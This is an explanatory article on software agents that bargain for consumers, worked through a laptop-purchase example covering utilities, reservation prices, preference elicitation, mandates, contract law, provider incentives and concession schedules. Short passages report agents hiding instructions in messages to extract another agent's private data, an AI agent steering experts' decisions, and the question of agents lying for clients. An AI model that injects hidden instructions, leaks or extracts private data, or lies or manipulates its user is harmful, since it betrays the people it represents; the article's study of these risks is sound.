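# Automated negotiation agents that bargain for a consumer: making concessions and judging offers

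## How two software agents bargain over a purchase

A consumer's negotiation agent is software that bargains with a seller on behalf of one buyer. It makes offers, reads the seller's offers, and decides how much to concede and when to accept or leave. The seller usually has its own program, the firm's agent, which does the same. Computer scientists have studied such pairs since the 1990s as automated negotiation. *Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) describes the process as a search in which each side has a set of deals it would accept, and the two propose deals until they find one in both sets or the talks end.

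Most consumer purchases involve no bargaining. The shop sets a fixed price, and software can help the customer only by finding a cheaper shop. An auction gives buyers some influence over the price, but its rules exclude counter-proposals and, as Jennings and colleagues point out, may leave little room for strategy. In an ordinary ascending auction, a buyer who knows what the item is worth to her can simply keep bidding up to that amount. Bargaining has no equally safe strategy, because a buyer who opens by naming the most she would pay will probably pay it. A neutral mediator looks for terms that suit both sides, whereas a consumer's agent represents only the buyer and counts a dollar off the price as a gain even though the seller loses that dollar.

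Suppose a buyer wants a refurbished laptop that a firm lists at $1,000. An equivalent laptop costs $900 elsewhere, so her agent should pay at most $900. The agent first offers $700 and has ten rounds to reach a deal. The laptop cost the firm $760, but the buyer's agent does not have this information.

### One session, move by move

Two agents usually bargain under the alternating-offers protocol, in which they take turns to accept the other side's last offer, make a counter-offer or leave. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) describes a strict form in which the agents can communicate nothing else, so they cannot give reasons, plead or threaten. Agents built on large language models bargain in ordinary sentences, but they make much the same moves. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), language models haggled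 over cars, electronics and houses, and a separate model classed each of the buyer's messages as an acceptance, a rejection or a wish to continue.

A round is one move by the buyer's agent followed by one by the firm's. In round one, the buyer's agent offers $700 and the firm's agent asks for $980. Both make concessions over the next rounds, and by round nine the buyer's agent offers $830 and the firm's agent asks for $850. The buyer's agent accepts the $850 at the start of round ten. The buyer gets her laptop for $50 less than the other shop charges, and the firm makes $90.

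The buyer's agent could instead have sent a tenth offer of, say, $835. The firm's agent could then only have accepted or refused it, because no round remained to answer a counter-offer. If it refused, the buyer would have paid $900 elsewhere, and the firm would have kept a laptop that cost it $760.

Zhu and colleagues allowed thirty rounds and treated unfinished talks as a rejection, while other test settings use a time limit. Some also reduce a deal's value over time by multiplying it by δ^t, where t is the share of the available time that has passed and δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.9, a deal at the very end is worth a tenth less than the same deal at the start. In the laptop example, a deal keeps its full value until the ten rounds run out.

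Both agents know what is being negotiated, but each knows only its own preferences. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which describes a test market for language-model buyers and sellers, divides information the same way. The product description and the maximum number of rounds are public, and each side's price limit is private. In this example, both agents know about the $1,000 and the ten rounds, but neither knows the other's limit ($900 or $760). A firm that watches its competitors' prices can still make a decent guess at the $900.

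### What a deal is worth to each side

To compare offers, an agent needs a number for how good each possible outcome is for its side. That number is the outcome's utility, and designers usually scale it from 0 to 1. For the laptop, two straight lines will do, with p as the price in dollars:

- buyer's utility = (900 − p) / 200
- firm's utility = (p − 760) / 240

The buyer's utility is 1 at her opening offer of $700 and 0 at $900. The firm's is 1 at the list price and 0 at cost. A price of $850 gives the buyer 0.25 and the firm 0.375, but comparing these numbers doesn't show who did better, because each is measured on its own scale. Vente and colleagues note that multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten would not change its decisions.

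A side's reservation value is the utility it gets if there is no deal. On the buyer's scale above, this value is 0, which corresponds to a reservation price of $900. Her budget is separate. Even with $1,500 in the bank, she should refuse to pay $950 for something that costs $900 elsewhere. The firm's reservation price here is $760. This is a simplification, because a firm that expects another customer to pay $820 next week should hold out for about that much today.

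The zone of agreement is the range between the two reservation prices, where both sides prefer a deal to no deal. It runs from $760 to $900, so there is $140 to divide. Neither agent has both figures, and the buyer's agent has only the upper one. If the other shop charged $750, there would be no zone of agreement because no price would suit both sides, and even a good agent would end the negotiation without a deal.

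An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could make it better for one side without making it worse for the other. When price is the only issue, every price in the zone is Pareto-optimal, since moving from $850 to $840 gives the buyer $10 and takes $10 from the firm. Zhu and colleagues call their own price negotiations zero-sum because the two sides' interests are fully opposed in this way. The term describes the division of the $140 well but the decision to walk away poorly, because neither side gets any of the $140 if the talks fail.

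A second issue softens the opposition. Suppose the firm can add a year of warranty that costs it $25 and is worth $60 to the buyer. At $850 without the warranty, the buyer is $50 better off than with no deal and the firm $90. At $890 with it, the buyer is $70 better off and the firm $105. The first deal was therefore not Pareto-optimal, although nothing in the price alone would have given that away. For purchases of this sort designers commonly score each issue separately and add the scores up, weighted by importance:

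u(offer) = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here each e is the score for one issue, such as price or warranty, and the weights w sum to 1.

### The agent's loop

What happens inside the agent between one offer and the next? Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, divide the work among three components. The bidding strategy picks the next offer. The opponent model estimates what the other side thinks of any given offer. The acceptance condition determines whether to take the offer that has just come in. The initials give the design its name, BOA. For the laptop the loop looks like this:

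```
limit = 900                       # reservation price
history = empty
offer = 700
send offer                        # round 1

for each round from 2 to 10:
    reply = the firm's move
    if reply is "accept":  buy at offer; stop
    if reply is "leave":   buy elsewhere; stop

    add reply to history
    update the opponent model from history

    candidates = offers the bidding strategy allows now,
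                 none above limit
    next_offer = the candidate that the opponent model
                 rates best for the firm

    if the acceptance condition holds for reply,
       given next_offer and history:
        accept reply; stop

    offer = next_offer
    send offer

if the firm accepts the last offer:  buy at offer
otherwise:                           buy elsewhere
```

Baarslag and colleagues have the agent work out its counter-offer before judging the offer in hand, even though it may never send the counter-offer, because comparing the two helps it decide whether to accept. Suppose the firm's agent has just asked for $850. If the buyer's agent was about to offer $855, it should accept. If it was about to offer $820, it may have reason to hold out. The design also allows rules other than accepting any offer at least as good as the agent's own next one.

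The opponent model matters less in a negotiation over price alone than its place in the loop suggests. Most of the models Baarslag and colleagues considered estimate the other side's preferences, so that the agent can choose, among offers equally good for its own client, the one the other side will like best. When price is the only issue, there is just one such offer, and the firm clearly prefers a higher price. An estimate of the firm's lowest price, or of its next move, would be far more useful, and the agent can use a model of that kind instead. Estimating preferences becomes useful again once the two sides also negotiate the warranty.

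Separating the components also helps explain why an agent does well or badly. An agent may predict its opponent very well and still get poor deals because it concedes too fast, and a researcher can't tell from its average score which part failed. Baarslag and colleagues examined 21 agents from the 2010 to 2012 rounds of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a yearly tournament, and showed that most fit the three-part design. They also combined components from different agents into new agents that outperformed the originals.

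### From Kasbah to language models

The agents in Kasbah, an online marketplace at the MIT Media Lab, were among the earliest programs to bargain for consumers. *Kasbah*, by Chavez and Maes, explains that a user gave a buying agent a desired price, a highest acceptable price and a date to buy by, and chose one of three curves for raising its offer over time. The user could also insist on approving any deal. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, reports a trial on 30 October 1996 that opened a version of Kasbah to 171 symposium guests with play money. In six hours the guests created 625 agents, whose offers were binding, and 510 of them made deals. "Frugal" agents, which raised their offers late, paid about 25 units for a mug, and "anxious" ones paid about 45, but 90% of the anxious agents got a mug, compared with 65% of the frugal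 ones. For most other goods the frugal agents closed deals more often, perhaps because users kept changing their agents' prices during the day. Chavez and colleagues had kept the agents simple because early testers disliked handing a purchase to software they could not predict, and they concluded that trust limited such agents more than technology did. *Kasbah@MIT* (Smith, 1998) describes a successor in which agents again closed deals for their owners. The same year, Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings turned such price curves into general formulas for making concessions.

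From 2010 the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) gave researchers a common testing ground, and for the next decade most progress came from agents that exchanged only offers. Language models then let people instruct an agent in plain words. In December 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude interview 69 employees about what they would buy and sell, then bargain for them without consulting them again. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose trades the employees carried out. The older ideas are still in use. The baseline agents in *From Chats to Markets* plan a strategy and model the opponent before they write a message. *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (de Jonge, 2025), an open textbook whose latest chapter was added in November 2026, teaches opponent modelling alongside game theory.

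### What the firm brings to the table

Kasbah's guests and Anthropic's employees were trading with people much like themselves. A consumer who faces a firm is usually in a weaker position, partly because the firm bargains much more often. A firm that sells thousands of laptops can have its agent reply with $980 to half of the buyers and $950 to the rest, then keep whichever price earns more. It can also learn how common buying agents behave. If a buyer's agent raised its offer in equal steps from $700 to $900 over the ten rounds, each step would be about $22, and a firm's agent that recognised the pattern could work out the $900 limit from the first two offers. Vente and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, conclude that an agent should be predictable to its own user and to nobody else, though such an agent is hard to build. Companies that operate buying agents also gain experience, however,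 and one that ran the same agent for a million shoppers would have plenty.

The firm also tends to know more. It knows its own costs and may have records of what a buyer has looked at and paid before. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which tested five language models as agents, the better-informed side consistently captured less of the gain, the opposite of what one would expect. The buyer came out ahead by 0.17 to 0.41 in normalised utility when only the seller was informed, and the seller led by 0.25 to 0.36 when only the buyer was. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) points to a likely reason. Seller agents that knew the buyer's priorities could represent them accurately, but used the knowledge to accommodate the buyer and conceded without getting anything of value in return.

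A consumer should not count on that, because the fault lies in how these agents use information, and a firm could correct it by putting a stricter decision rule around its model. Knowing less than the seller can also prevent a deal. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), purchasing agents bargained with better-informed suppliers. The suppliers' share did not rise steadily with their information advantage, but in one of the two series of tests, a moderate information gap cut the rate of agreement almost to zero.

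Finally, the firm may run a stronger model, whose cost it can spread over many sales. Sellers have a commercial reason to invest in one. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that shopping assistants on the seller's side increase sales and reduce returns. The experiments of Zhu and colleagues suggest that the quality of the seller's model matters more than that of the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, switching between buyer models changed the average discount by at most 2.6% of the retail price, or $26 on a $1,000 laptop. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, switching between seller models changed it by up to 14.9%, or $149. GPT-3.5 was the weakest model in the study, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact ratio may not hold for current agents.

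## Recording what the consumer wants and what the agent may agree to

An agent that bargains only over price needs one number from its user, the most it should pay. If the seller can also vary the warranty and the delivery time, the agent needs to know how much of one term the user would give up for another. Few people have ever put these trade-offs into numbers, so someone has to work them out from what users can say about their preferences.

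### From wishes to a score

Suppose the buyer says that she cares mainly about price, would like a decent warranty and would rather not wait long for delivery. The agent can turn these preferences into a weighted sum of scores. A price of p scores (900 − p)/200, as before. No warranty scores 0, one year scores 0.5 and two years scores 1. Fast delivery scores 1 and slow delivery scores 0. The agent's first guess at the weights is 0.7 for price, 0.2 for warranty and 0.1 for delivery.

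The firm's agent now proposes two packages:

| | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $840 (score 0.3) | $860 (score 0.2) |
| Warranty | one year (0.5) | two years (1) |
| Delivery | fast (1) | slow (0) |
| Utility with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.21 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.41 | 0.14 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.34 |
| Utility with weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.45 | 0.10 + 0.40 + 0 = 0.50 |

Offer A wins with the first weights and offer B with the second. If the weight on delivery stays at 0.1, the order flips when the weight on the warranty passes about 0.32. The agent therefore only needs to determine whether the warranty weight is above or below this value to choose correctly between these two offers.

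It is awkward to ask a person for weights, because a weight means nothing apart from the scale it multiplies. A weight of 0.7 on a price scale $200 wide makes each dollar worth 0.0035. A one-year warranty adds 0.10, so the agent treats it as worth about $29. If the designer had made the price scale only $100 wide, the same weights would value the warranty at about $14. A user rating the importance of price from 1 to 10 cannot allow for the width of the scale. It is safer to ask how much more she would pay for the laptop with a one-year warranty than without one. If she answers $60, and the weight on delivery stays at 0.1, the weights on price and warranty come to about 0.56 and 0.34. Offer B then beats offer A by only about $4.

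Adding up scores also assumes that the issues do not affect one another, an assumption known as additive independence. *Towards Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (2013) warns that this excludes many common preferences. For example, if the buyer needs the laptop by Friday, when a course starts, a laptop at $750 with a one-year warranty and slow delivery would arrive too late to be of use, yet it scores 0.625, far ahead of offer A. The simplest fix is to forbid slow delivery instead of scoring it. A more complex formula could represent such interactions, but the user would have to answer more questions to fill it in.

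### The price at which to walk away

The agent has to score the alternative the same way it scores the offers. Suppose the other shop's $900 laptop comes with a one-year warranty and slow delivery. With the first weights, it scores 0 for price, 0.10 for the warranty and 0 for delivery, so the reservation value is 0.10. Offers A and B both score well above that.

With the second weights, the same laptop scores 0.20, so the agent has to update its reservation value too. If it kept the old 0.10, it would be willing to pay $860 for a laptop with no warranty and slow delivery. The buyer would save $40 but lose a warranty that is worth $80 to her under the new weights.

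With several issues, the reservation price also depends on the rest of the package. The first weights give these limits:

| Package | Most the agent should pay |
|---|---|
| No warranty, slow delivery | $871 |
| One-year warranty, slow delivery | $900 |
| One-year warranty, fast delivery | $929 |
| Two-year warranty, fast delivery | $957 |

An agent that used $900 as its limit for every package would overpay for the first and turn down good deals on the last two. The program must also let the price score go below zero for prices above $900, or it would treat $901 and $990 as equally good.

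The $900 itself should be the full cost of the alternative, which is rarely the number on the price tag. The other shop might charge $865 plus $15 for shipping. If there is a 4% chance of a fault that would cost the buyer $250 in repairs and trouble, that adds $10. Half an hour spent ordering and setting up the return paperwork adds another $10 if she values her time at $20 an hour. The total is $900. The agent then subtracts whatever this firm's deal would cost on top of the negotiated price:

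reservation price = price of the alternative + its other costs − the other costs of this deal

If the firm adds $12 for shipping, the reservation price falls to $888. The reservation price also reflects any further searching the buyer would have to do if the talks failed, but not the hours she has already spent, because she cannot get those back whichever laptop she buys.

An alternative can also disappear before the talks end. If there is a one-in-five chance that the other shop will sell out, and the next cheapest equivalent costs $950, the expected cost of failing to agree is 0.8 × 900 + 0.2 × 950, or $910. A buyer who dislikes uncertainty might pay slightly more. If the laptop is worth only $880 to her, her limit is $880, because she would rather do without one than pay $900.

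Her budget is not part of this calculation, because having more money does not make the alternative more expensive. It matters only when it is lower than the calculated limit. If she has $850 to spend, she cannot accept a deal at $880, even though it is a good one, but the agent should tell her about it in case she can find another $30.

A budget and a reservation price are easy to confuse because a person can state a budget at once but needs to do some research to work out a reservation price. A form that asks for a "maximum price" may collect either. An agent could avoid the mix-up by asking what the user would do if this deal fell through and, separately, how much she can spend. If the budget is higher, the part of the agent that talks to the firm does not need it. Withholding the budget from that part also prevents it from leaking the figure, which is a real risk with language models.

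### Finding out without wearing the user out

*Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining* (2014) describes a shopper who tries to rank every possible deal so that the agent has nothing to guess, and finds it about as much work as comparing all the offers herself. The paper proposes that the agent instead use a partial ranking to filter out the clearly worse offers and return a shortlist. That suits a catalogue search, but in a ten-round negotiation the user would have to keep choosing from shortlists, so the agent would save her little work.

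However, the agent can learn a lot from a few comparisons, without the buyer having to think about weights. For example, a third offer, C, might cost $800, with no warranty and slow delivery. If the buyer prefers A to C and C to B, and delivery still has a weight of 0.1, the weight on the warranty must lie between about 0.11 and 0.21.

With more issues and offers, the algebra gets complicated, and the agent has to look for the best fit. In *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (2020), the agent receives an incomplete ranking of offers from its user and searches for a utility function that ranks them as similarly as possible. The paper suggests Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings, as one measure of similarity. It also notes that people do not necessarily use an explicit utility function. A function that fits the ranking well therefore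 predicts the buyer's choices among offers like those she ranked, but may be wrong about other kinds of offers.

ANAC made this problem its main task in 2019. Agents received a ranking of some possible deals instead of their user's utility function. In 2020, an agent could also ask its simulated user to rank more deals, but each question reduced the agent's final score. This penalty represented the annoyance a real person would feel if their software kept asking them questions.

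In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (2017), Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues suggested that an agent should estimate the expected value of the information to decide whether a question is worth the annoyance. Suppose the agent thinks the weight a buyer gives the warranty is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4. Offer A is worth $20 more to her than offer B if the weight is 0.2, and $20 less if it is 0.4. If the agent guesses, it has an even chance of picking the worse offer, so she loses $10 on average. A question that reveals the weight is therefore worth $10, and the agent should ask it if answering would bother her less than losing $10.

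The value of the question depends on the offers available. If the firm cut the price of offer A to $800, A would be the better offer with either weight, so the answer would change nothing. This is a good reason to delay some questions until the bargaining has begun, as Baarslag and colleagues recommended. The agent can then skip questions that turn out not to matter and ask about two real offers instead of imaginary ones.

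Sometimes the agent must act without an answer and without any idea of how likely each answer is. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes a cautious rule for this situation, called minimax regret. For each option, the agent works out the most the buyer could lose by taking it instead of the best one, then picks the option with the smallest such loss. If the warranty's weight could be anything from 0.2 to 0.35, wrongly choosing offer B could cost the buyer $20 and wrongly choosing offer A about $7, so the agent picks A.

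An agent can also save the user effort by starting from a guess and letting her object. *Towards Case-Based Preference Elicitation* describes an earlier system that filled the gaps in a user's answers with default preferences. It then showed her the option it rated best and some extremes, such as the cheapest and the quickest flight, and adjusted the defaults in response to her criticisms. The paper itself proposes asking a new user a few questions, finding the earlier user whose preferences look most similar, and borrowing the rest from that person. This works well for ordinary tastes, but the borrowed preferences may be badly wrong for a buyer with an unusual need, such as a laptop by Friday, unless the agent asks about such needs directly.

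Language models have made the interview the easiest method, since the buyer can simply explain what she wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, then sent agents to trade books for them. They also ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs. Anthropic reasonably calls this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, but random guessing would have scored 50%. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

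A longer interview is one remedy, and text the buyer has already written is another. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave a language model people's past reviews and asked it to predict their choices on six datasets from Amazon and Goodreads. It performed about as well as a conventional recommender trained on around a million recorded interactions, and combining the two kinds of data worked better than using either alone. A bargaining agent could likewise combine an interview with a few rankings. It would need the rankings anyway. A model may predict from a buyer's reviews that she will like a sturdy laptop with a long warranty, but she would have to compare priced offers for the agent to learn whether she would pay $30 or $80 for the second year of the warranty.

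### What has changed since 2017

Baarslag and colleagues reviewed the field in 2017 and concluded that no existing system could fully represent a person, even in renewing a phone contract. Trading bots ran without human help but followed simple rules. Agents in research competitions exercised more judgment, but were usually given their users' preferences in advance. Negotiation support systems worked closely with people but left the decisions to them. Baarslag and colleagues argued that a representative agent would have to act independently, exercise judgment and work closely with its user. They said that accurate knowledge of the user, a long-term perspective and the user's trust were still missing.

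The agent also needed an accurate description of the deal itself, including which issues were open and which options each one had. Ordinary users could not be expected to write this description formally, and a very detailed one could make even a single offer computationally hard to score. One suggestion was to keep two models, a detailed one for the agent's calculations and a simpler one for talking to the user. Language models have removed much of this difficulty because they can read a product page, list the issues and explain the trade-offs in ordinary English, while the agent keeps its exact scores in a separate program. However, *Project Swap* found that a fluent conversation can still leave the agent with large gaps in its information.

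The paper also raised a problem that better questions will not solve, which is that people judge a deal partly by how they got it. Drawing on psychological research, Baarslag and colleagues listed feelings about oneself, the process and the relationship with the other side as things that matter besides the terms. People may also reverse their preference between two outcomes when a gain is presented as a loss. A buyer might be happy to pay $850 until she learns that her neighbour paid $830. Her agent could add some of these considerations to the utility function, but it should probably first ask her whether there are tactics she would be ashamed of.

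The long-term perspective matters more for a phone contract that an agent renews every year than for a single laptop purchase. Preferences change, and an agent that relies on old answers will pursue something its user no longer wants. Repeated dealings also let the two sides trade a favour now for a favour later. Progress here is harder to see. Anthropic's Project Deal lasted a week, so its agents had little chance to notice anyone changing their mind.

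To help users trust agents, Baarslag and colleagues wanted agents to return control to the user at the right moments and explain the possible consequences in terms she could understand. For small purchases, they thought a guaranteed range of outcomes might be enough, like the price bounds Uber gave for a ride. People have since let agents make real purchases with less reassurance, as Anthropic's employees did in Project Deal. However, those employees worked for the company that made the model, and they risked little in a week of trading items like snowboards and ping-pong balls.

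### The mandate

The agent also needs to know what it is allowed to do. A mandate is the user's statement of the agent's task and the limits of its authority. For the laptop, it might look like this:

```
buy:            one refurbished laptop of the listed model
walk away at:   $900 with one-year warranty and slow delivery;
                recalculate for other terms
spending cap:   $930 in total, including shipping
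never accept:   a sale without the right to return the laptop;
                a subscription of any kind
ask me first:   if a good deal would exceed the cap;
                if the offer contains a term not covered here
may disclose:   the model I want, my delivery area
keep private:   my price limits, my deadline, my other purchases
may not:        make false statements
record:         every message, every offer, the final terms
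expires:        after ten rounds
```

The spending cap makes the agent ask the buyer before agreeing to a large sum, even if the reservation price would allow it. Under the first set of weights, a two-year warranty and fast delivery would justify paying up to $957. Those weights are estimates from a few answers, so the buyer may not want the agent to rely on them alone for a large purchase. An ordinary program should check both limits before the agent accepts any offer, because a language model can misapply limits it has been given. A payment card with its own $930 limit adds a second safeguard.

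The list of terms never to accept covers what the weighted sum handles badly, since a low enough price can outweigh anything else in the sum, including a missing right of return. But it is best to keep the list short, because each entry can block a deal that the user would have liked.

Deciding when to consult her is harder. She ends up doing the negotiating if the agent asks about every offer, but if it never asks, she discovers its misunderstandings only when the parcel arrives. Baarslag and colleagues left the timing and frequency of such handovers as an open research question, and the value-of-information calculation gives at least a partial answer. A firm's agent may not keep an offer open until she replies, so the mandate should also include instructions for when she doesn't.

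Her approval may be a weaker safeguard than it looks. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to work through a dataset with an AI agent. On each of four analytical decisions, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The specialists went along with the agent 86% of the time. Asked later to justify their choices, 77% repeated its arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. A shopper shown a message recommending offer B, with a large "approve" button, is unlikely to be harder to lead than these experts were in their own field. The agent could instead show her both offers without a recommendation, let her choose, and then point out any conflict with her earlier answers.

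The disclosure rules have to cover both the firm selling the laptop and the company that runs the buyer's own agent. The firm should learn only what it needs to make an offer and deliver the laptop, but its agent may try to get more. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report, describes an experiment with over 180,000 negotiations in which one agent tried to trick another into revealing private information by hiding instructions in its messages. Bisaha (2026), in *AI agents can save you money*, warns that people who want the most from such agents must share more of their private lives with technology companies that have a mixed record on user data. Purchase histories and old reviews would help an agent guess what a warranty is worth to its user, so better representation means giving up some privacy. The mandate can at least limit the use of that material to this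 purchase and specify when the company must delete it.

The mandate should also include a rule about honesty, such as whether the agent may invent a rival offer of $820 to get a better price. Baarslag and colleagues note that, under the ethics of the legal profession, lawyers may lie for their clients in negotiations and are to some extent expected to, and they ask whether agents should do the same. They would hold the user responsible for both the goals she sets and the methods she permits, which seems reasonable only if she has a real choice of methods and can see which ones the agent used. A ban on lying also protects the user, because a false statement can give the firm grounds to cancel the contract.

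The record lets her check all this afterwards. It should include the mandate and the product description as they stood at the time, along with the full exchange of messages. If the firm's agent promised a new battery and the laptop arrives with an old one, she can use the saved message as evidence.

### Whom the deal binds

If the agent ignores the mandate and agrees to pay $950, a buyer in the United States will probably owe the firm the money. The main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. Under it, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The official commentary treats such a program as a tool and holds the person who uses it responsible for the results. Under the similar federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because software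 helped to make it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person concerned.

A buyer represented by a human would be in a somewhat different position, because the law of agency sometimes lets a client escape a deal that her representative had neither actual nor apparent authority to make. *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, an article for legal professionals, applies this idea of authority to Project Deal, where one agent bought its owner a snowboard the owner already had. The article raises the questions of whether the owner had authorised that purchase and who should pay when an agent strikes a bad bargain or invents a detail.

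The comparison is imperfect because US agency law has traditionally regarded a computer program as an instrument, not an agent. An instrument has no authority to exceed, so the snowboard's new owner would have to rely on other arguments, such as mistake. If the buyer's agent offered $8,500 for the laptop instead of $850, the firm could hardly claim not to have noticed, and a court might release the buyer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also lets a person undo certain errors she makes when dealing with a firm's program, if the program gave her no chance to correct them. That rule fits her own typing or clicking errors better than bad decisions by her software. Legislators wrote both statutes with much simpler programs in mind, and courts may yet distinguish an agent that interprets instructions from one that follows a price curve.

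In the European Union and the United Kingdom, general contract law also usually starts from the rule that the deal binds the person who put the software to work. But consumer law gives her a right to cancel that most American buyers lack. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive and the UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, someone who buys goods from a business at a distance can generally cancel within 14 days of receiving them, without giving a reason. A buyer whose agent paid $950 could return the laptop and buy the $900 one, although she might have to pay the return postage. The United States has no general federal right of this kind for online purchases, which is why the sample mandate requires a right of return.

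European law also requires the firm to make the consumer explicitly acknowledge that an order commits her to pay, typically through a clearly labelled button. Otherwise, the order does not bind her. Legislators imagined a person reading the button. It is less clear how the rule applies when her agent presses it, or when two agents agree in a chat that has no button. Firms that want enforceable deals may therefore ask the consumer herself to confirm, even if her mandate lets the agent agree for her.

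Some of the buyer's rights do not depend on the agent's skill. In the UK, for example, a business cannot use its contract terms to escape liability to a consumer for faulty goods, so the buyer keeps this right even if the agent carelessly accepts such a term. Buyers have far fewer of these protections when the agent deals with a private seller.

### Whose side the provider is on

The company that supplies the agent has interests of its own. Suppose it earns a 5% commission from sellers. It would earn $42.50 on a laptop sold at $850 and $41.50 on one sold at $830. The company loses only a dollar when its agent saves the buyer another $20, but it loses the whole commission if the agent ends the negotiation without a deal. It is therefore more tempted to close deals that the buyer should refuse than to push up the price of good ones.

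Whether charging the buyer a share of her savings works better depends largely on how the provider measures them. If the fee is 20% of the discount from the $1,000 list price, the provider earns $10 from a deal at $950 and nothing if the agent sends the buyer to the other shop, where she would pay $900. Basing the fee on savings below $900 would remove the incentive to close the worse deal. However, the provider would still earn nothing for correctly advising her to leave, and it would have a reason to overstate the other shop's price. A flat subscription avoids both problems, but it rewards the provider for running a cheap model and ending the talks early.

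Human brokers and lawyers face similar temptations, but they owe their clients legal duties of loyalty. Whether a software provider owes its users anything comparable depends largely on their contract, which the provider normally writes. Providers do not know their own legal exposure either. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its plans for a stock market listing that out-of-control agents could expose it to legal risks of unknown size.

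In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had been consulting law firms about how an agent should represent someone in a negotiation. Colliander summarises the story, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the talks. The company reportedly wanted to learn how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. It explored having the user sign a document, much like a power of attorney, confirming the agent's task and the rules the agent must follow. It was also considering how often an agent should check in with its user, and how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic declined to comment, and Colliander's summary gives no sign that it has adopted any of these ideas.

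A signed mandate would give the buyer clearer evidence of what she had asked for. It could also help the provider, which might point to her signature if a deal went wrong. Seeking a reasonable outcome may conflict with loyalty to the buyer, especially if the same company supplies the seller's agent. If $830 is achievable, a buyer's agent that settles for $850 because it seems fairer has given away $20 of her money. She may be content with that, but the mandate should let her decide.

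Anthropic's researchers also looked to the rules for human intermediaries. According to Colliander, their report on *Project Swap* notes that an American stockbroker must seek the best available price, and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The laptop buyer could run a small version of that test herself before the agent sends its first offer. She ranks five or six sample packages, the agent ranks the same ones without seeing her answers, and they discuss any pair they ordered differently.

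## Choosing the opening offer and the pace of concessions

Once the buyer's agent has its mandate, it must choose a first offer and decide how quickly to improve on it. Both choices depend on its aspiration level, which is the least utility it demands in its own offers at a given moment. When only price is at stake, each aspiration level corresponds to a price. A level of 0.5 on the buyer's scale means the agent will currently offer up to $800.

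An opening offer that is too generous can be expensive. In *What to Bid and When to Stop*, Baarslag (2014) retells how the inventor Leo Baekeland went to sell his photographic paper business to George Eastman of Kodak. Baekeland planned to ask for $50,000 and doubted he would get even half, but Eastman spoke first and offered $1 million. The laptop buyer's agent doesn't know the firm's lowest price either, but it avoids Eastman's mistake by opening at $700, below the firm's cost of $760. If it had opened at $800, it could not have bought the laptop for less.

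### Schedules that follow the clock

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998), defined a family of time-dependent tactics, which, like Kasbah's price curves, calculate each offer from the time that has passed. A buyer's offer at time t is

offer(t) = min + α(t) · (max − min)

Here min is the lowest price worth trying, max is the reservation price, and α(t) is the share of the range between them that the agent has given up so far. A seller's agent starts from the top of its own range and subtracts the same kind of share. Faratin and colleagues proposed two formulas for α:

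- polynomial: α(t) = κ + (1 − κ) · (t/T)^(1/β)
- exponential: α(t) = exp[(1 − t/T)^β · ln κ]

T is the deadline. The opening constant κ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the range that the agent gives up at the start. The shape parameter β determines when it gives up the rest. Both formulas equal κ at time zero and 1 at the deadline, so an agent that follows its schedule to the end offers its reservation price at the deadline.

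For the laptop, the range is $700 to $900, T is 10 and κ is 0. Writing e for 1/β, the polynomial formula becomes

offer(t) = 700 + 200 · (t/10)^e

| Round | Boulware (e = 5) | Linear (e = 1) | Conceder (e = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $700 | $720 | $826 |
| 5 | $706 | $800 | $874 |
| 8 | $766 | $860 | $891 |
| 9 | $818 | $880 | $896 |
| 10 | $900 | $900 | $900 |

A Boulware schedule barely moves until the deadline is close. The name comes from Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for making unions one offer and sticking to it. A conceder gives up most of the range at once and then has little left to offer. The linear agent adds $20 every round. (Some later papers use e for β itself, so their Boulware agent with e = 0.2 is the one with e = 5 here.)

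The conceder's range starts at $700, but its first offer is $826 because the formula gives $700 at time zero and the first offer is calculated one round later. A designer who wants all three agents to open at $700 can count the first round as time zero and spread the increases over the other nine rounds.

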